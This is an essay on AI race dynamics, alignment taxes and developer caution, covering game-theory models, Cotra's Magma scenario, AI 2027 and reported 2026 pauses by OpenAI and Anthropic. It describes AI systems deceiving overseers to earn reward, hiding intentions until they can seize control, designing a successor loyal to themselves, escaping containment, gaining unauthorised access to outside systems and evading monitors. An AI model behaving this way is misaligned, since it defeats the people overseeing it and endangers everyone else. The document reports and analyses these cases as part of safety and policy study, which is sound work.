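Leaders who see no danger would reject the deal even if they trusted their rival completely. If they came to believe slowing down would cut the risk by two percentage points, they would want the deal, and would only then have to worry about the rival cheating.

If Karnofsky is right, a treaty would help less than it would in a true prisoner's dilemma, where developers want to stop but don't trust each other. Developers who see no reason to stop would probably refuse to sign or look for ways around it. But good evidence of danger could change their minds, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma everyone may already believe the evidence and still be unable to stop. Karnofsky also suspects that some people would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business ever. More evidence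 wouldn't change their minds, because they already accept that the danger is real. A government could still pass a law to stop them without their consent, but somebody would first have to persuade that government, and perhaps rival governments too.

Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma may have fitted better around 2019, when there were only a few leading companies and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, though he thinks a slowdown then would have been moderate, and less useful because researchers had less to do with the extra time. Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders were privately more afraid than they admitted. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to have secretly wanted to slow down, and that this would surprise him of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China. Several company leaders, including Musk, publicly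 backed a slower pace in September 2026, which counts against Karnofsky's view if they meant it.

Karnofsky's argument also defends his employer, Anthropic. If rivals will race whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic does less harm by taking part. Karnofsky says he isn't neutral, since he works there and is married to its president. That's a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though he may still be right about what other companies want.

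### How hard is the steam engine?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company isn't confident that the arrival of powerful AI will go well. It doesn't commit to one estimate of how hard alignment is, and Olah's scale illustrates that uncertainty by comparing alignment to problems of increasing difficulty. Inventors improved the steam engine over many decades, largely by trial and error. The Apollo programme needed hundreds of thousands of people and a great deal of money, but its engineers knew roughly what they had to build. Mathematicians have no clear route to a proof for P versus NP, and money alone wouldn't give them one.

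The scale doesn't define what makes two problems equally hard. One reader of Dickens's post took it as a measure of total effort, so you could replace the labels with person-hours. On that reading, a problem as hard as the steam engine takes as much work as the steam engine did, but the work needn't consist of building things that sometimes explode. Another reader thought the easy end of Olah's scale meant that something like today's training and testing methods would keep working up to superintelligence.

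Hubinger is confident that developers are up to the challenge, but only if it lies at the easy end of the difficulty scale. He still takes the Apollo level seriously, because people can check today's models by reading what they did, and will lose that check once AI does things too complex to follow. A reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that developers already have some evidence about the hard part, having built intelligent systems that don't ruthlessly pursue a single aim. Karnofsky makes much the same argument, but it concerns systems that people can still check, so it isn't evidence of how AI will behave when they can't.

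Dickens replied to Hubinger in January 2026 that even if the problem is at the easy end of the range, we probably still die. He notes that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps don't need brakes, and Cugnot didn't fit any to his vehicle. According to one story, he drove it into a wall as a result. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build that vehicle knowing only about pumps, and dying if anything goes wrong.

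He describes two routes to extinction. In the first, a company successfully aligns an AI that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then uses the same methods on a superintelligence. The methods fail because of problems that a little tinkering would solve, but the new AI passes the tests that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can fix them. In the second, the company knows how to align a superintelligence but doesn't take the time, because a rival is close behind or because its chief executive wants power.

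Several readers objected that the first route just describes a way for alignment to be hard. They have a point, because if a method works on weak systems and fails on strong ones, the problem that matters is still unsolved, however little work the repair would take. Another reader asked why Dickens considered failure likely rather than just possible, since developers will build many intermediate systems and a new fatal flaw needn't appear at every step. Dickens's main reason is that nobody can predict the properties of something much smarter than themselves. This is a good reason to be unsure whether the methods will carry over, but it doesn't show that they probably won't.

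One way to classify the two routes is to imagine that the company has no rivals and ten more years. It would then avoid the second route, unless the chief executive is the problem, because it already has a working method and only needs to use it. The second route is therefore an institutional failure. The company might still fail by the first route, because extra years won't help if only the real superintelligence can reveal the flaw. That failure would be technical, but if the company could have found the flaw by moving in smaller steps, institutions would share the blame for letting it hurry.

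Dickens puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over, which he calls an off-the-cuff estimate. The first route is closed in that case, so most of the 10 percent presumably comes from failures like the second. Let *g* be the chance that the methods carry over. Even if everyone always died when they didn't, the chance of extinction in an easy world would be

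0.1*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 − 0.9*g*

This is above 50 percent only if *g* is below about 56 percent. Dickens's claim that we would "likely" die therefore depends mainly on the technical route. If the methods carry over, his position is much closer to Karnofsky's, since both would then expect humanity to survive while running an appalling risk.

The 10 percent may still be too low for some of these easy worlds. If the old methods work on a superintelligence only after six months of careful adjustment and testing, a company with a rival close behind has a reason to skip that work. It would have little to skip if the methods worked without extra effort.

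## Would competing developers adopt a known alignment solution?

Even if researchers found a method that reliably aligns AI, published it, and convinced the head of every leading company that it works, the companies would still have to decide whether to use it. If using it took six months or made their products worse, each company's decision would depend on how close its rivals were and how much it minded losing to them.

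### What the tax costs, and when

The alignment tax can be money, delay or lost performance, and each affects a company's competitive position differently. A rich company can spend more on computing power without falling behind. Delay is worse, because three months of safety checks give rivals three months to release something better. Lost performance continues to hurt the company after release, because customers will keep noticing if an aligned coding assistant fails at a tenth of the jobs that an unaligned one can do.

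*Alignment Tax* describes Christiano's two remedies. If all developers agree to accept the tax, nobody falls behind, but the tax stays the same size. If researchers reduce the tax, developers need less of an agreement.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, asks how the safety tax changes as a technology becomes more powerful. Some safety problems are "once-and-done". For example, fire-resistant materials also protect buildings much larger than those they were first designed for. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new ways in, so defenders must keep spending. Many problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of garbled signals by letting the receiver repair them, but they make every message slightly less efficient.

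Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by the total amount spent on each, and defines the tax as safety spending divided by capability spending. Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety, a tax of 10 percent, and its capability spending later reaches $100 billion. If the safety work only had to be done once, safety spending is still $1 billion and the tax has fallen to 1 percent. If the necessary safety spending has grown to $30 billion, the tax is 30 percent. A company's willingness to pay today's tax is therefore weak evidence about whether it would pay a later one.

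He expects the tax on a typical technology to rise to a peak and then fall. Weak technologies need little safety work, and mature ones need only the routine use of known precautions. In between, somebody also has to pay for the research that discovers those precautions. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. That timing would be awkward because the prize for winning would also be enormous by then.

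He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, while one that required a thousand times as much spending on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. He guesses that the next most important factor is how suddenly the peak arrives. If a breakthrough raised the necessary tax from 10 to 30 percent overnight, the developer that had spent $10 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety would have to spend another $2 billion on safety before it could safely spend more on capability, while a less careful rival could spend the same amount on pulling ahead.

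Developers may not need to pay the tax on everything they do, however. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests keeping expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If such an agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one and does 1 percent of the work, the total cost rises by only

0.01 × (20 − 1) = 19 percent

This could work well for tasks that are obviously dangerous, such as designing viruses. It offers less reassurance about an AI that wants to cause harm, because the AI could choose a task that looks harmless. It also does little to reduce delay if the developer has to finish its safety checks before releasing anything.

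### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer can maintain without losing to a close rival. Teams differ in capability, *c*, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by an equal amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

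Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the laggard accepts defeat, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works and nothing when it doesn't, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To win, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and that is then roughly what it can expect to get. It will undercut the leader if

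*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *D* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore can't keep its safety above *D* ÷ *e* without provoking the laggard to overtake it. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Raising enmity to 1 lowers safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. The leader wins in both cases but has to take these risks to stay in front.

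The paper doesn't consider a safety method that gets cheaper, but the same reasoning covers it. Let complete safety cost *t* units of speed instead of 1. The laggard must then give up *D* ÷ *t* of its safety to overtake, and the leader can afford complete safety if

*t* × *e* ≤ *D*

If a reliable method takes six months to apply and the leading developer is three months ahead, it will use the method in full when enmity is 0.5, but only half of it when enmity is 1. Halving the time the method takes helps as much as doubling the lead or halving the enmity. Technical researchers can make the method faster to apply, and governments and company leaders have more influence over the lead and the enmity.

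Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
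| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams don't know where they stand. A small cut in safety then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning, and the team runs the extra risk whenever it wins. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows exactly how small a cut would let it take the lead. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores and can try each other's products, which puts them closer to the bottom row. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy, though, because teams that keep secrets find it harder to trust each other and agree on limits.

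Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, so coming second is worthless apart from any goodwill towards the winner. It also assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking and can't make agreements, and it treats safety only as a disadvantage. In a discussion of the paper titled *AI arms race*, one reader pointed out that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. If an unsafe AI often ignores instructions, for example, its makers have a commercial reason to fix it. But that reason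 disappears once the AI follows instructions well enough to sell, which may be long before it is safe enough to trust with a real chance to take over.

### A danger that everyone shares

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger restrains the laggard a little, because overtaking the leader means running a greater risk than the leader would. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) removes this restraint by assuming the risk is the same whoever deploys AI first.

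Let *V* be the value of an aligned AI to the winner, *p* the chance that the AI is aligned, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *R* the cost of a catastrophe to each side. If the winner takes everything, the two options are worth

deploy first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*

let the rival deploy: −(1 − *p*)*R*

A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, so the harm cancels out when either side compares these options. Deploying first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*. With invented values of *V* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *I* = 10 and *R* = 1,000, deploying first is worth −460 and letting the rival deploy is worth −500. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the figures would be −960 and −1,000, and deploying first would still be better by 40.

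Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which both sides race although each expects to lose by deploying. In this example, it covers every value of *V* between 20 and 1,020. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because more of the races become bad for the people in them. It doesn't lead anyone to race who wouldn't have raced before.

Fear can make a developer race harder if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being aligned and the rival's only 40 percent, deploying first has an additional benefit of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Tan points out that several company heads justify their part in the race this way. By the same formula, a developer would have reason to hold back if it thought its rival was more careful, but few developers seem to think that about their rivals.

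Both of Tan's options assume that somebody deploys. If nobody does, both sides get 0, which is much better than −460, so a side that was sure its rival would wait should wait too. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND Corporation model in which the players choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. He argues that once a race is under way, each side has to assume that the other is speeding up. It would be hard to stay confident that the rival will wait, because if AI keeps becoming more valuable, each side will expect the other to deploy it eventually and will want to act just before then.

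Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. They illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs leave out most of the dangers of racing. The winner may lose control of its AI, or a small group may use the AI to seize power. A rival that expects to lose may start a war to avoid losing. Rapid change may break down the institutions that society relies on, or people may gradually hand their power over to AI. They say these dangers rest on quite different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the others. If these dangers reduced the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, and from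 racing together from 2 to 1, a country would do better to hold back as long as the other did. It would still want to race against a country that was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but they find such certainty implausible, and they argue that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race.

They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate everyone else. In Tan's model, if the loser could expect 40 percent of the benefits, the value of AI at which racing becomes worthwhile would rise from 20 to 100 in the example above. They also suggest deterrence, because a penalty that falls only on the country that races doesn't cancel out as the harm from a shared catastrophe does. Tan similarly proposes a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys AI without a safety certificate. But to make the developer as cautious as society would want, the deposit would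 have to be twice one side's loss from a catastrophe, and he admits that nobody could pay that.

Neither argument will persuade the developers Karnofsky has in mind, who don't believe in the danger and so see no reason to change the payoffs. A known alignment solution could even weaken Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, because it would remove one of the main reasons not to race. A government that trusted the solution might worry less about losing control of its own AI and more about a rival building advanced AI first. It would have strong reason to use a quick solution, but the same competitive pressure would still discourage it from using a slow one.

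### Telling a real solution from a false one

Developers in these models know how safe their systems are. Real developers have to judge a method by its test results, and a false solution may do well in tests too. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with contour lines, each showing how much safety spending would keep the risk at a certain level. If people understand a technology well, the lines run close together, and a little more spending makes it much safer. With AI the lines may be far apart, so a developer that pays a 10 percent tax might not know whether it has reduced the risk to one in a thousand or only to one in three.

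Competition makes this uncertainty worse because it favours cheap methods. Say researchers have proposed ten methods and only one really works. It always passes the available tests, while each of the others has a 30 percent chance of passing. If a method passes, the chance that it is the real one is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27

If the real method is the most expensive and developers choose the cheapest one that passes, they will choose the real method only when all nine false ones fail. If the false methods pass or fail independently, the chance of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent. If better tests cut each false method's chance of passing to 5 percent, it would be 63 percent. The developers in this example are willing to pay for safety but don't know that the cheaper methods are unsafe.

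The false methods could be honest mistakes, like those in Anthropic's August 2026 experiments that didn't generalise beyond a single benchmark. Researchers would have much more trouble catching a method that taught an AI to behave well only until it had a real chance to take over.

### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks even real progress on safety can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can understand it. They are then unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they will probably allow deployment even if it is unsolved.

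If Dai is right, solving the visible problems removes leaders' reason to delay deployment. For example, an AI might have a visible problem that would take six years to fix and a hidden one that would take five. The visible problem delays deployment long enough for researchers to fix both. If extra funding lets them fix the visible problem in three years, leaders deploy the AI two years before the hidden one is fixed. But if somebody makes the hidden problem visible, leaders wait until it is fixed too. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and that working on very visible problems may do more harm than good.

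His examples of visible problems include an AI that helps terrorists or announces that it wants to wipe out humanity. He was reluctant to name hidden problems, because most readers would either not understand them or not take them seriously. After many requests, he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI may greatly improve coordination within large organisations, which would let wealth and power concentrate in fewer hands. Another is that AI may need to be good at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research.

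Alignment could become one of the visible problems. Dai thinks MIRI focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, officials would see no reason to hold back, although most of the problems on his list would remain. On this view, a known alignment solution could bring disaster closer even if every developer adopted it.

Several readers doubted that leaders delay deployment even for visible problems. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying an AI they knew had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic problems. Dai answered that his argument then applies only to problems that do delay deployment, which keeps the logic intact but makes the argument much narrower. If few visible problems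 delay deployment, fixing them does little harm, but making hidden problems visible also does less good.

Another reader distrusted any argument that people shouldn't improve something because others will respond badly. Dai replied that many safety researchers already argue this way against making AI more capable, which would also be harmless if everyone else acted responsibly. The same reader worried instead that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The reader's example was training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the answers more pleasant but can also reward the AI for hiding its faults.

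Working on some visible problems may also help researchers solve hidden ones. Dai attributes this view to Christiano, who might say that researchers have to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai would ask him whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The problems Dai considers hard to see may also become obvious later. A reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that Shlegeris asked in a 2023 talk how technical research could improve the alignment plan of a company about to deploy a transformative AI. The reader took this to mean working on problems that companies don't yet recognise but will by then, so that the research is ready when they want it. Dai is less hopeful that companies will recognise the philosophical problems in time. Another reader thought the best time to work on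 the gravest dangers might be just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate those dangers in experiments. This seems right for deception, which researchers can already study, but not for a problem that appears only after AI has transformed the economy.

The argument is weakest when safety work has little effect on the date of deployment. A safety improvement can lead a company to release an AI earlier only if the company would otherwise have waited for that improvement. Dai felt uneasy when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. A reader replied that if Carlsmith didn't help write the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse document.

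One reader suggested building an AI that people can correct, so that they could postpone most of the philosophical problems and solve them at leisure. But somebody would have to decide when and how to correct it, and the reader acknowledged that public pressure could replace good answers with bad ones. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai hopes future AI advisers will understand the problems he can't get people to see. He admits this depends on making AI good at philosophy, a task people also neglect.

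Another reader thought leaders already understand alignment but ignore it because of money, power and the race to build AI. If someone made alignment cheap enough, the reader wrote, these leaders would "magically understand alignment overnight". This may well be true of a problem that leaders know about and find too expensive to fix. But researchers are unlikely to produce a cheap solution to a problem they haven't noticed.

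## How much caution to expect from developers

People who predict an AI takeover have to assume something about how careful developers will be, but they often don't state the assumption. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, stated hers in her 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if companies take few precautions, though she doesn't claim that they will take so few.

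### Cotra's careless company

Cotra makes two assumptions about how companies behave. Under "racing forward", they train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. Under "naive safety effort", they work hard to make models behave well in everyday use but take only the most obvious precautions against takeover. She also assumes that companies can eventually get an AI that can do scientific research by itself by scaling up a familiar training method, which rewards a model for doing well on many varied tasks, mostly as judged by people.

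Her fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex. Magma's staff care about safety. They reward honest and helpful behaviour, look for lapses, and adjust the training when they find one. They then retest Alex until it passes every test they can devise. But people make mistakes when they judge its work, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward than honesty. Alex understands this, much as a student in an English class knows which political opinions please the professor. It learns to look trustworthy at all times and to deceive people when that earns a higher reward.

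Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. Technology changes so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing, and eventually Alex can get more of whatever it wants by seizing control than by pleasing its overseers. If Magma catches an early attempt, it penalises the behaviour in training. Cotra thinks this would probably teach Alex to be more patient.

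Cotra thinks a company could be sincerely committed to safety and still behave like Magma, because it can sell its product once it has fixed everyday misbehaviour. She set aside the question of whether companies would be this careless because conversations about takeover kept turning into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs. She wanted to establish first what would happen if people did very little.

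She writes that many safety researchers hope companies will push ahead until they reach a dangerous zone and then pause. She is much less optimistic, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to build enormously powerful AI, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She thinks people could coordinate to be more careful, but only after a lot of preparation.

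If Magma stops racing but keeps its naive methods, it holds Alex back for a year and runs more tests of the same kind, which Alex passes, so Magma learns little. If Magma keeps racing but adopts better methods, it might train Alex using what it can read of the model's internal computation. Cotra considers such methods potentially safer, but nobody had used them to train a leading model in 2022, and a company in a hurry might not get them to work in time. She warns that a company that races may make only a naive effort for this reason. Her story changes most if Magma slows down and uses the time to look for deception that its ordinary tests can't find.

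### Two more careful companies

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. The safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to slow down, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

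If the committee carries on, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and within a few years the AIs kill almost everyone. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, confirms that it has been deceiving people and shuts it down. The company then builds new systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, although a very small group ends up with enormous power.

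The slowdown saves people only because the researchers then manage to align the later systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider this part of their story technically optimistic. If the researchers had failed, the slowdown would only have postponed the catastrophe.

The alignment roadmap for the AI 2040 proposal, which is still a rough draft, starts with a more responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but they still lean toward going ahead and will take a large risk to win. The roadmap advises them to use most of their lead for a pause once AI can automate both AI research and safety work, because it can then do much of the safety work for them.

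According to the roadmap, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even with this responsible leader, and real companies will probably behave much less sensibly. So pessimists don't need to assume that developers will be as careless as Magma.

The three fictional companies suggest looking at how much of its lead a real company would give up, and under what conditions. Magma gives up none, OpenBrain gives up some if a warning frightens the people in charge, and the roadmap's company plans to give up several months even if nothing has gone wrong.

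### The record up to September 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This brings Anthropic closer to what Cotra calls "racing forward", because a company is most tempted to skip precautions when the race is close.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that AI agents being tested at several companies gained unauthorised access to outside systems during 2026, and that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Cotra, by contrast, assumes in her story that Alex can't freely exchange information with the internet until Magma decides to deploy it, and that Magma's engineers can easily shut it down before then.

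Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training in mid-August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Six days after that run began, it started releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

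OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of its work before restarting on October 1. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. OpenAI said the agents hadn't found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

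These repairs make it harder for an AI to escape, but they don't change what it would do if it escaped. Containment would help Magma while Alex is in the lab, but much less once Magma has deliberately given Alex work in the outside world.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This was probably expensive, since the company had planned to start selling the model within weeks. But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Elon Musk made a similar point in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

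### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the pressure on the companies came from their own staff. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Training uses a lot of computing power, so OpenAI may have had less to lose from a pause than usual.

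Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further the next day in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He fears that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

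Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He says an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the danger. This partly answers Cotra's worry about naive methods, since Amodei wants the time for specific research and not just for more tests. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees.

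He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators. Musk agreed in three words, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

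Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The companies promised to let evaluators in, which doesn't directly slow anyone down, and left the slowdown to a future agreement. A developer would do the same whether it wanted to slow down but feared losing to its rivals or only wanted to look responsible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says the evaluators haven't received everything the companies promised. He thinks the companies are doing some good by letting them in, but are withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

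### From October to December 2026

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next leading model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei saying that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

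Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were also moving. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

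Six weeks is a long delay if the race is close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks, compared with about an eighth in OpenAI's 11-day pause. Freedom Bunker also says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If so, at least one rival kept releasing models rapidly while Anthropic waited.

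Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay shows much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including a new model in September and two more on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. But Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its October filing for investors, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the filing, Anthropic presented the delay as a way to protect the model from theft, while its later account puts more emphasis on alignment.

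Tech Trenches also mentions a longer delay. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. This is the closest example from 2026 to what the roadmap's responsible leader would do, although Anthropic was delaying a release, while the roadmap's company would stop making its AI more capable.

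The November announcement included a smaller promise. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a model before using it to help build its successor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the voluntary version inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

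Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capability. The waiting periods could then add at most

6 × 14 = 84 days

under Anthropic's promise, and between 360 and 540 days under Amodei's proposed law. The real delay would be shorter, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. The law might therefore provide something like the extra year that Amodei asked for in September, but Anthropic's own promise provides less than three months. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the period may grow.

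*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether. Amodei cites the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds this belief or how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If fear of rivals is the main obstacle to a pause, Amodei should say yes.

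OpenAI made a similar promise a few hours later. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. The company also says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

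OpenAI wants companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted.

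### Pausing before and after an incident

OpenAI's September pause after the incident seems more careful than carrying on would have been, but less careful than checking for weaknesses beforehand. In 11 days its agents found weaknesses that it could have looked for before the incident, and it had a strong reason to look in August. In OpenAI's defence, some of the flaws were in widely used software and nobody had known about them, but the company was already training agents that could find such flaws.

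How much a pause says about a company's caution depends on how likely a careless company would be to do the same. After a public incident, even a careless company might pause to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would pause after an incident 95 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. Someone who began with even odds on which kind of company it was should then think it careful with probability

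0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

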